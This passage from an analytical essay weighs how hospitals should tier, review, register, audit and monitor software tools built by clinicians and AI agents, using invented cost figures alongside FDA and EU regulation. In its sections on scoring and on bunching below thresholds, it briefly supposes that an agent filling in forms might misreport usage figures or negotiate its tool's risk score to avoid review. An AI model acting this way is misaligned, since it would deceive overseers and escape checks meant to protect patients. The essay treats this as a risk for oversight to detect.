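The bias came from the structure of the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code was not enough to cause it. A hospital could therefore avoid much of the bias by having a fresh session do the grading. This takes almost no extra effort and is worth doing, although it does not remove misunderstandings that the two sessions share.

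*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) gives each of an agent's skills a trust level, ranging from drafting actions that never run to acting freely with an audit afterwards. No agent can edit these levels. A fixed program may lower a level after a serious failure, but only a person may raise it. This rule is also useful for oversight tiers, where it would let software make a tool's duties stricter but require a person to relax them.

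*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, proposes a more lenient rule, under which a skill would gain autonomy after behaving reliably over many uses and lose it after one safety violation. When failures are rare, a good record over a few dozen uses is weak evidence. The message sorter's record would be even less informative, because nobody reads the messages it closes and the record would stay clean however many patients it ignored.

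### When a review is worth its cost

The tiers indicate which tools need a review, but not whether a particular review is worth the money. For that, the hospital can compare the losses a review would prevent with its cost. A review is worthwhile when

$$r \cdot q \cdot (1-d) \cdot n \cdot L > c$$

where *r* is the share of faults that the review removes, *q* is the error rate per use, *d* is the chance that someone catches an error before it takes effect, *n* is the number of uses before the next grading, *L* is the average loss per uncaught error and *c* is the cost of the review. This is ordinary expected-value arithmetic applied to the question, not a regulator's formula.

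Suppose that a review costs $2,000 and removes half the harmful faults, so *r* is 0.5. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Tool | *q* | *d* | *n* | *L* | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rota script | 0.05 | 0.9 | 200 | $20 | $10 |
| Dose calculator | 0.001 | 0.5 | 10,000 | $5,000 | $12,500 |
| Message sorter | 0.002 | 0 | 20,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 |

The hospital should review the calculator and the sorter but not the rota script. Although the script has by far the highest error rate of the three, its errors do little harm and the nurses notice most of them.

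Since the inputs are invented, it matters more how wrong they could be. This table changes one input at a time and shows where each decision flips:

| Input | Rota script: review if | Dose calculator: skip if | Message sorter: skip if |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q*, error rate | Never; even 1 gives only $200 | Below 0.00016 | Below 0.00002 |
| *d*, chance of a catch | Never; even 0 gives only $100 | Above 0.92 | Above 0.99 |
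| *n*, uses | Above 40,000 | Below 1,600 | Below 200 |
| *L*, loss per error | Above $4,000 | Below $800 | Below $100 |
| *r*, faults removed | Never; even 1 gives only $20 | Below 0.08 | Below 0.005 |
| *c*, cost of review | Below $10 | Above $12,500 | Above $200,000 |

A hospital can look up *c*, count *n* from a few weeks of use, and measure *d* by planting errors. If colleagues caught wrong doses as often as clinicians in the earlier study caught wrong readings of heart tracings, *d* would be about 0.75 and reviewing the calculator would still prevent $6,250 in losses.

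A little evidence on *r* comes from *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), which tested a separate auditing agent on tools that other agents had written to block unsafe actions. The audit cut the share of risky tools from 44.78% to 8.20% in one test and from 15.89% to 1.87% in another, reductions of 82% and 88%. Those tools had unsafe code patterns and incomplete checks, which may be easier to spot than a wrong medical formula, so 0.5 seems a reasonably cautious guess for a dose calculator. Using 0.82 instead would not change any of the three decisions.

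The estimate of the error rate is less certain. For the calculator, *q* is the chance that the code has a serious fault multiplied by the share of uses in which that fault gives a wrong dose. If the chance is 1 in 100 and the share is 1 in 10, *q* is 0.001. IMDRF suggests setting the chance of a software failure to 1 when estimating risk, which would make *q* 0.1 and the losses prevented $1.25 million. That assumption is useful for ranking tools, but in this calculation it would justify almost any review of almost any medical tool.

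The average loss is also a guess, and it can leave out rare disasters. The $20 figure for the rota script is based on an uncaught error wasting a few minutes. If one uncaught error in fifty left a ward short of staff and caused $200,000 of harm, the average loss would be at least $4,000 and the script would reach the break-even point.

Errors in the inputs also multiply. No single input for the dose calculator has to be very accurate, but if *q*, (1 − *d*), *n* and *L* were each 1.6 times too high, the true figure would be about $1,900 and the review would cost more than it saves. The sorter's inputs would each have to be more than three times too high to have the same effect. The decision about the sorter is therefore fairly safe, but the one about the calculator could change after a month of real data.

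The rule has two further weaknesses. Patients bear most of *L*, while the hospital pays *c*, so a hospital that counted only its own losses would review too little. Also, *c* should include the benefit that users lose while they wait. If the calculator saved the wards $100 a day and the review took fifteen days, the total cost would be $3,500. The review would still be worthwhile, but at a hospital with a six-month queue, waiting might cost more than the faults.

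### When there are more tools than reviews

The rule assumes that the hospital can carry out every review that is worth its cost. Suppose instead that staff and agents in a large hospital group build 1,000 tools a month, and that three reviewers can each check 20 a month. Of the 1,000 tools, 900 resemble the rota script, 80 the dose calculator and 20 the message sorter.

The rule recommends 100 reviews, but there is capacity for only 60. If the reviewers take the tools with the largest expected losses first, they check all 20 sorters and 40 of the calculators:

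$$20 \times \$200{,}000 + 40 \times \$12{,}500 = \$4.5 \text{ million}$$

Picking 60 tools at random would prevent losses of about $300,000, one-fifteenth as much. The exact ratio depends on the invented mix, but the three types differ by a factor of sixteen or more, so a rough grade is enough to rank them correctly.

The line should also be higher when reviewers are scarce. A tool that would prevent $3,000 of losses is worth reviewing if a reviewer is available, but in this example its review would displace that of a calculator worth $12,500. The hospital should publish the higher line, because builders who expect a review and never get one will eventually start using their tools without it.

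That leaves 40 calculators. They should not go into use merely because nobody had time to look at them, and the group has better options:

- It could pay for 40 more reviews, which would cost $80,000 and prevent losses of $500,000.
- It could run each calculator automatically on a set of textbook patients. If this cost $50 and removed only 30% of the faults, it would still prevent losses of $7,500 per calculator.
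- It could review one good kidney calculator and have every ward use it, though a fault that survived the review would then affect every ward.

The textbook patients are the most useful check for the effort involved, and they take almost none of a reviewer's time, so the group should probably use them before any full review. The remaining calculators could wait, or run alongside the usual method without anyone relying on them.

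Reviewers are scarce even where the tools come from ordinary suppliers. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports a survey of health service organisations in England that had 14,848 digital health technologies in use. English law requires a formal clinical risk assessment for such technologies, but 70% had no documented safety assurance and only 17% were fully assured. The organisations had on average one full-time clinical safety officer each, which the researchers think overstates the time available because most officers also had other jobs. That is roughly 70 technologies per officer, not counting anything that clinicians or agents build for themselves.

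### Fixed lines or case-by-case scoring

The tiers are mostly fixed lines, while the cost rule scores each case. Both give the same result for the rota script, the dose calculator and the message sorter, but they can differ. If one clinician used the calculator 50 times before its next grading, a review would prevent only $62.50 in losses, yet the calculator would stay in tier 3. Conversely, an agent's program might send 20,000 appointment reminders. If 1% were wrong, patients caught half of those and each uncaught error cost $50, a review would prevent $2,500 in losses and pay for itself. But no review would be required, because the program's errors are minor and it would therefore be in tier 2.

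Fixed lines are quicker to apply and easier to predict. A program can apply them to 1,000 tools in seconds, and builders can find out their duties before starting work. Fixed lines also leave less to argue about, because whether a tool has permission to edit prescriptions is not negotiable. Liu and colleagues concede that different users of their framework may score the same agent differently, so a builder, or an agent acting for one, may try to negotiate the score.

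The case for scoring is that tools vary more than any table can capture. Fixed thresholds also gave Whoop and New York's employers a reason to stay just below them, and strict ones can discourage valuable tools. Liu and colleagues raise this objection against their own framework, citing software that listens to consultations and writes the notes, which the National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. They answer that early warning of a serious risk helps developers build safeguards, which is true if the warning leads to a prompt review.

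A hospital with few reviewers should use fixed lines by default and score only the exceptions. A reviewer could move any tool up a tier. To move one down, the builder would have to provide a measurement, such as a count of uses or the result of a test with planted errors, and accept a limit on the tool that keeps the measurement true. The clinician with 50 uses could ask for tier 2 if the calculator were set to stop working after the fiftieth use. The hospital should not accept estimates of *q* or *L* for this purpose, because these are the inputs an optimistic builder can most easily get wrong.

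### Registering everything or exempting small tools

Registration is the lightest duty, but its cost matters because it would be the only requirement for 900 of the 1,000 tools in the capacity example. A ten-minute form would take $10 of a ward manager's time at $60 an hour. A full review of the rota script would prevent $10 in losses, but the form would prevent none of them directly.

The argument for registering everything is that a hospital cannot rank or recall tools it does not know about, or trace other tools built by the same model when one turns out to be faulty. IMDRF notes that where software is installed affects how quickly anyone can deactivate a faulty version and trace its users. In the English survey, some organisations said they could not supply the data because they had no central register.

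But a duty to register does little if nobody enforces it. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) finds that ways to register agents are becoming mainstream while enforcement remains disjointed. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite a survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 29% had enforced policies for keeping an inventory of their AI. *How are AI agents used?* counted about 4,888 public tools for agents in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026, and warns that such counts will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them.

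Size is a poor guide to risk, so a tool should not be exempt just because it is small. The message sorter might be only forty lines long. A better exemption would cover scripts that an agent runs once in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they cannot affect other systems, and then deletes. The hospital would register any other tool automatically when it first needed something the hospital controls, such as a place in an agent's library, access to patient records or a second user's account. The system would fill in the permissions, location and hash, and a person would supply only the purpose and an owner. The message sorter would be registered when it first requested access to the clinic's inbox, and the request would be refused because the tool has no owner.

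A dose calculator on a clinician's own laptop would still escape oversight, because the clinician types in the numbers and the program never connects to the hospital's systems. The hospital can only give the clinician a reason to register it. It could offer to test any registered calculator immediately on the textbook patients, and this clinician would learn within a minute that the program calculates the wrong clearance for women.

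## Checking whether the line is in the right place

The textbook patients can reveal the calculator's fault only if the clinician registers the calculator. A hospital usually knows least about the tools it has decided not to examine, and if the threshold is too high, those tools will cause much of the harm. A threshold that is too low is easier to notice, because reviewers see every tool that turns out not to have needed review.

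### Random audits below the line

The most direct check is to draw tools at random from below the line and give them the full review they escaped. The rule for planted errors applies here too. If 1% of all those tools had a serious fault, 300 random ones would all be sound only about 5% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

A hospital group that checks 300 tools below the line and finds no serious faults can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all its tools below the line have one. If there are 10,000 such tools, up to about 100 could still have a serious fault.

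| Serious faults found in 300 audits | 95% upper bound | Faulty tools this allows among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 210 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 260 |

The table assumes that auditors recognise every serious fault. If they recognise only half, all the bounds double.

Even 100 faulty tools would not prove that the line is in the wrong place. At $2,000 each, reviewing all 10,000 tools would cost $20 million, or $200,000 for each faulty one. That would be worth the money if the faulty tools resemble the message sorter, but not if they resemble the rota script. The group would do better to look for what the faulty tools have in common. If most of them convert units, it could raise the tier of every tool that converts units and leave the others alone.

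Audits also take time away from reviews. The three reviewers in the capacity example can check 60 tools a month, so 300 audits would take all their time for five months. If they spent a tenth of their time on audits, they would need more than four years, and builders would have replaced many of the tools by then.

Sampling more heavily from the tools thought likelier to be faulty saves effort. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 tools can open patient records, and that these include 80 of the 100 faulty ones. Thirty audits among the 500 would almost certainly find a faulty tool, while thirty spread over the whole register would have about a 26% chance of finding one. The group should still draw some audits from the whole register, in case it has guessed wrong about where the faults are.

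An audit can't check a tool that is missing from the list. New York's inspectors had this problem when they drew their sample from employers that had already published an audit. A hospital could also ask fifty randomly chosen staff to show what software they used that week. It would have to promise not to punish anyone for the answers.

### Clustering just under the line

If builders steer their tools below a threshold, there should be more tools than expected just under it and fewer than expected just above. Economists look for the same pattern, called bunching, in tax returns.

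Suppose a hospital group waives independent review for calculators with fewer than 500 uses a year, and takes the builder's word for the number. The register might then look like this (the data are invented):

| Declared uses a year | Calculators | |
|---|---|---|
| 350–399 | 24 | ████████████████████████ |
| 400–449 | 22 | ██████████████████████ |
| 450–499 | 38 | ██████████████████████████████████████ |
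| **Line at 500** | | |
| 500–549 | 5 | █████ |
| 550–599 | 14 | ██████████████ |
| 600–649 | 17 | █████████████████ |
| 650–699 | 16 | ████████████████ |

A smooth trend would put about 20, 19 and 18 calculators in the three bands from 450 to 599. The band just below the line holds 38, which is 18 more than the trend predicts, and there are 18 fewer than predicted just above the line. This pattern would appear if builders had moved 18 calculators from just above the line to just below it. Chance alone would produce a count as high as 38 in that band less than once in 4,000 tries.

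Steering is only one explanation. Some builders may have set their calculators to stop at 499 uses, which is a lawful redesign and probably what the group wanted. Others may have copied a colleague's form. If the waiver covered "500 or fewer", anyone who guessed a round 500 would also fall just inside it without thinking about the rule. The group can separate these explanations by comparing the declarations with its usage logs and with declarations from before it announced the waiver.

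The test needs a quantity that varies smoothly, which a four-tier scheme doesn't provide. For categories, the group could check whether the number of tools with a favourable description jumps after a rule change. The American College of Radiology (2026), commenting on proposed American exemptions for radiology software, worried about makers who choose inaccurate product codes, the labels that would determine exemption. A sudden rise in filings under an exempt code would justify a closer look.

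A smooth histogram doesn't rule out misreporting. People who misreport a number tend to change it only as far as they must, which creates a bump near the threshold. An agent filling in the form can write 310 as easily as 490, and then no bump appears.

### Tracing incidents back to a tier

A third method is to trace harm back to how the tool was classified. For each incident involving software, the hospital records the tool, its version, its tier and the answers that put it in that tier. If tier 2 tools keep causing injuries, either the line or one of those answers is wrong.

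Device regulators already collect incident reports. The main duties are in Part 803 of the FDA's regulations and Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation:

| Who reports | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either, within 30 days; within 5 working days if urgent action is necessary | Serious incidents within 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious threat to public health |
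| Hospital | Deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within 10 working days | No duty under the regulation, though national law may impose one |
| Individual clinician or patient | Voluntary | Voluntary under the regulation |

Many AI-built tools fall outside these duties, including software that American law does not count as a device and tools that a European hospital makes under the in-house exemption.

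Even for regulated devices, reports are probably a poor count of failures. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) argues that it is often impossible to tell whether a device has a significant history of problems, because reporting is voluntary and there are few well-designed studies after release. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to adapt incident reports to faults specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms and patients who differ from those in the training data. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' group, told the agency that a misfiring device often means extra visits, extra tests and confusion. MedTech Dive reports that she thinks traditional measures rarely capture these effects.

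None of these comments measures how much goes unreported, but it is probably a lot, because someone has to suspect the software before reporting it. When the Epic model failed to flag a patient, the staff saw a case of sepsis and no sign of a software fault. The recall studies also suggest underreporting, since the makers with the most recalls may have had the most people watching for problems.

Uneven reporting can make the wrong tier look dangerous. In this invented example, the hospital monitors tier 4 closely and tier 2 hardly at all:

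| | Tier 2 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported injuries in a year | 4 | 20 |
| Share of injuries that anyone reports | 5% | 80% |
| Actual injuries | 80 | 25 |

If the hospital relied on the reports, it would tighten tier 4, although tier 2 causes three times as many injuries. It can partly correct for this by starting from patients instead of reports. A pharmacist could take every patient who bled while on enoxaparin, recalculate the dose and ask what software produced the original. This would find the missing factor for women even if nobody had blamed the calculator.

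### Yield above the line

The hospital records whether each review above the line led to a repair, a restriction or a refusal. If almost none did, the tier may include too many tools.

How rare "almost none" has to be depends on the stakes. A review is worth its cost if the chance that it fixes a serious fault is greater than

$$\frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{loss from one faulty tool}}$$

In the earlier invented example, a calculator with a serious fault gives a wrong dose in one use in ten. Colleagues catch half of those doses, and each of the others costs $5,000, so the loss over 10,000 uses is $2.5 million. At $2,000 each, reviews of calculators therefore pay for themselves if one in 1,250 fixes such a fault. For tools whose faults would cost only $10,000, one review in five would have to fix a fault. After 14 reviews of these lower-stakes tools in a row that changed nothing, the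 hospital could be fairly sure that fewer than one in five would fix a fault. It would need about 3,750 such reviews of calculators to be as sure that fewer than one in 1,250 would, so the method works best on tiers where little is at stake.

In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt some radiology software from review and reported how often its reviews had found problems. The agency looked at every 510(k) it had cleared over several years for one type of computer-aided detection software. It had put all of them on hold at some point, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Carey adds in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that many of the makers had already had a similar product authorised.

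That is strong evidence that these reviews were not a formality. But the FDA chose the product type while defending its own decision, and a hold may lead to a better test report without any change to the software. A hospital should count software repairs separately from requests for more paperwork.

A low yield can also mean that review works, because builders test their calculators more carefully when they expect an outside pharmacist to check them. To measure what reviewers catch, the hospital could excuse a random tenth of a low-stakes tier from review and audit those tools later. Builders wouldn't know in advance which tools would be excused, so they would still have to prepare for review, and the audit wouldn't measure how review affects their testing. To measure that, the hospital would have to announce the exemption for some wards and compare their tools with those from other wards.

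### How regulators move a line

American regulators can move a whole type of device. The FDA can reclassify it, as it did in 2020 when it moved several kinds of software that detect suspicious areas in medical images from class III to class II. It can also leave a type in class II and exempt it from the 510(k). The FDA has to consider such exemptions at least every five years, and anyone can petition for one. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), it generally weighs four factors:

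1. The type has no significant history of false claims or inherent risks.
2. Experts understand well which characteristics make it safe and effective.
3. Users would readily detect a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or the change would not materially raise the risk.
4. Changes are unlikely to put the device in a different class.

The radiology case began in October 2025 with a petition from Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software. The petition covered four types of software that detect, diagnose or triage findings on scans. A maker with one suitable clearance could have released further products without a 510(k), provided it trained users and had a plan for monitoring. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and says AI assists with only about 1% of American diagnostic radiology tasks. It blames regulation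 for the gap with Europe and Asia. Payment may also matter, since the American College of Radiology points out that practices receive no dedicated payment for checking and monitoring AI.

Most of the 45 or more comments opposed the petition. The college's members feared that the work of establishing safety would shift to clinics, and that a rush of exempt products would exceed the FDA's capacity to correct problems. If the FDA granted the exemption anyway, the college wanted makers to be audited before their first exempt product and required to take part in an independent registry. The college runs such a registry, so it has an interest in that condition.

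The FDA refused the petition largely because of the third factor. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would easily notice a harmful change because they see the images. The agency answered that a doctor reading a screening mammogram often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. It also objected that the petition gave it no way to evaluate each maker's monitoring plan.

A hospital should not copy the rule that a petition succeeds automatically if the FDA does not respond within 180 days. The agency answered this petition after 161 days. In a hospital with too few reviewers, a similar rule would exempt tools because nobody had read the request.

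In Europe, a national authority that is unsure about a product can consult the others, and a non-binding manual records the positions they agree on. A member state that wants a binding answer can ask the European Commission to decide whether a product is a device or which class it belongs in. Under Article 51, the Commission can also move a device or a group of devices to another class because of new scientific evidence or incident reports. The process is slow, but later makers can look up the answer. A hospital could keep a similar list of its hard cases, and the message sorter should be the first entry.

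### Less evidence before use, more monitoring afterwards

A regulator can leave the line where it is and change what it requires before release for tools above it. In its August 2026 paper, the FDA asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty about the benefits and risks of a generative AI device in return for stronger monitoring. Arnold & Porter say this monitoring might involve repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance. The FDA also asks how to divide the work among makers, hospitals, clinicians and professional societies.

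Four months earlier, the FDA had rejected makers' monitoring plans as a substitute for reviewing radiology software, partly because of the limitations of postmarket monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The two positions are compatible, since the paper concerns products with too many possible inputs and outputs to test in advance. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has also started a small pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use while exempt from authorisation. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

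Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after release to settle some questions about effectiveness. The monitoring proposals may need new legal powers.

Much of the argument about monitoring comes from more than 100 comments on an earlier FDA request, from 2025, about measuring AI devices in real use. MedTech Dive summarises the positions:

- **Makers** wanted no universal duty to monitor. AdvaMed, their largest American lobby, said existing quality rules were enough. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that a "locked" model, which doesn't change by itself, might need no monitoring at all.
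- **Hospitals and surgeons** wanted monitoring but thought makers should do it. The American Hospital Association said that some hospitals, especially rural ones, may lack the staff.
- **Patients** wanted monitoring and wanted to see the results. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, wrote that approval "is not the finish line — it is the starting line".

The argument about locked models is weak. A locked dose calculator becomes wrong when the drug's label changes and its cut-off is out of date. The National Center for Health Research makes the same point about radiology software, whose accuracy can fall when a hospital buys new scanners.

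The responses to the 2026 paper show a similar split over who is responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying for technology companies to be held responsible for the safety and performance of their devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants monitoring to be proportionate to each device's risk. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that current monitoring standards are too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well.

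If regulators accept less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards, the monitoring may never happen, because each group expects another to pay for it. With AI-built tools, there is often nobody else to hand the monitoring to, because the developer and the doctor may be the same person.

### When the trade suits an agent-built tool

Monitoring limits harm only if someone notices an error and reports it. Let *d* be the chance that a user catches an error before it takes effect, and *s* the chance that a user who catches one reports it. If the hospital switches the tool off at the first report, the average number of uncaught errors before then is

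$$\frac{1-d}{d \times s}$$

The error rate doesn't appear in the formula. A higher rate brings the first report sooner but does not change how many people the tool harms on the way. These figures are invented, except that *d* and the losses match the earlier examples:

| Faulty tool | *d* | *s* | Uncaught errors before the first report | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminders | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | $250 |
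| Dose calculator | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | $50,000 |
| Message sorter | 0 | – | No limit | No limit |

The trade-off works well for the reminders. If one in a hundred is wrong and the clinic sends 20,000 a year, it should receive the first report of an error within about three weeks, and an apology repairs most of the damage.

The decision to review the calculator is closer than it looks. On the earlier assumptions, only one calculator in a hundred has a serious fault, so the average loss under monitoring is $500 per calculator, which is less than the $2,000 cost of a review. The earlier case for review depended on a fault lasting for all 10,000 uses. If a single report stops the tool, even a review that removed every fault would be worth its cost only when users reported fewer than about one in 40 of the errors they catch. Many clinicians would correct a wrong dose by hand without reporting it,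 so the true rate could be above or below that. The hospital already plants errors to test detection, and it can measure the reporting rate by counting how many of the users who reject a planted wrong dose also tell someone.

The calculation also counts ten wrong doses as a $50,000 cost, but one of them could cause a fatal bleed, which no later report can reverse. Testing the tool on the textbook patients first costs $50 and removes some of the faults before anyone is at risk, so the hospital should do that even if it relies on monitoring to catch the rest.

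The trade fails for a tool that people seldom use. On these figures, a faulty calculator would produce its first report after about 200 uses, which would take four years for a clinician who uses it 50 times a year. The trade also fails when evidence of a tool's effects emerges slowly. The National Center for Health Research says that American clinics widely adopted older mammogram software before there was good evidence that it helped patients. Later studies found more false alarms and no clear reduction in deaths. The trade also fails when an agent keeps rewriting the tool, because each new version starts with no record.

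The hospital can get the missing feedback on the message sorter before anyone depends on it. In a shadow deployment, one of the methods the FDA is considering, software runs in the live workflow without affecting care. The sorter would mark messages for closing while a nurse kept reading all of them. If it handled 20,000 messages a year and wrongly marked one in 500, the nurse would find about three mistakes in a month. The clinic would save no time that month, but the patient whose new tablets made her tired would still get a reply.
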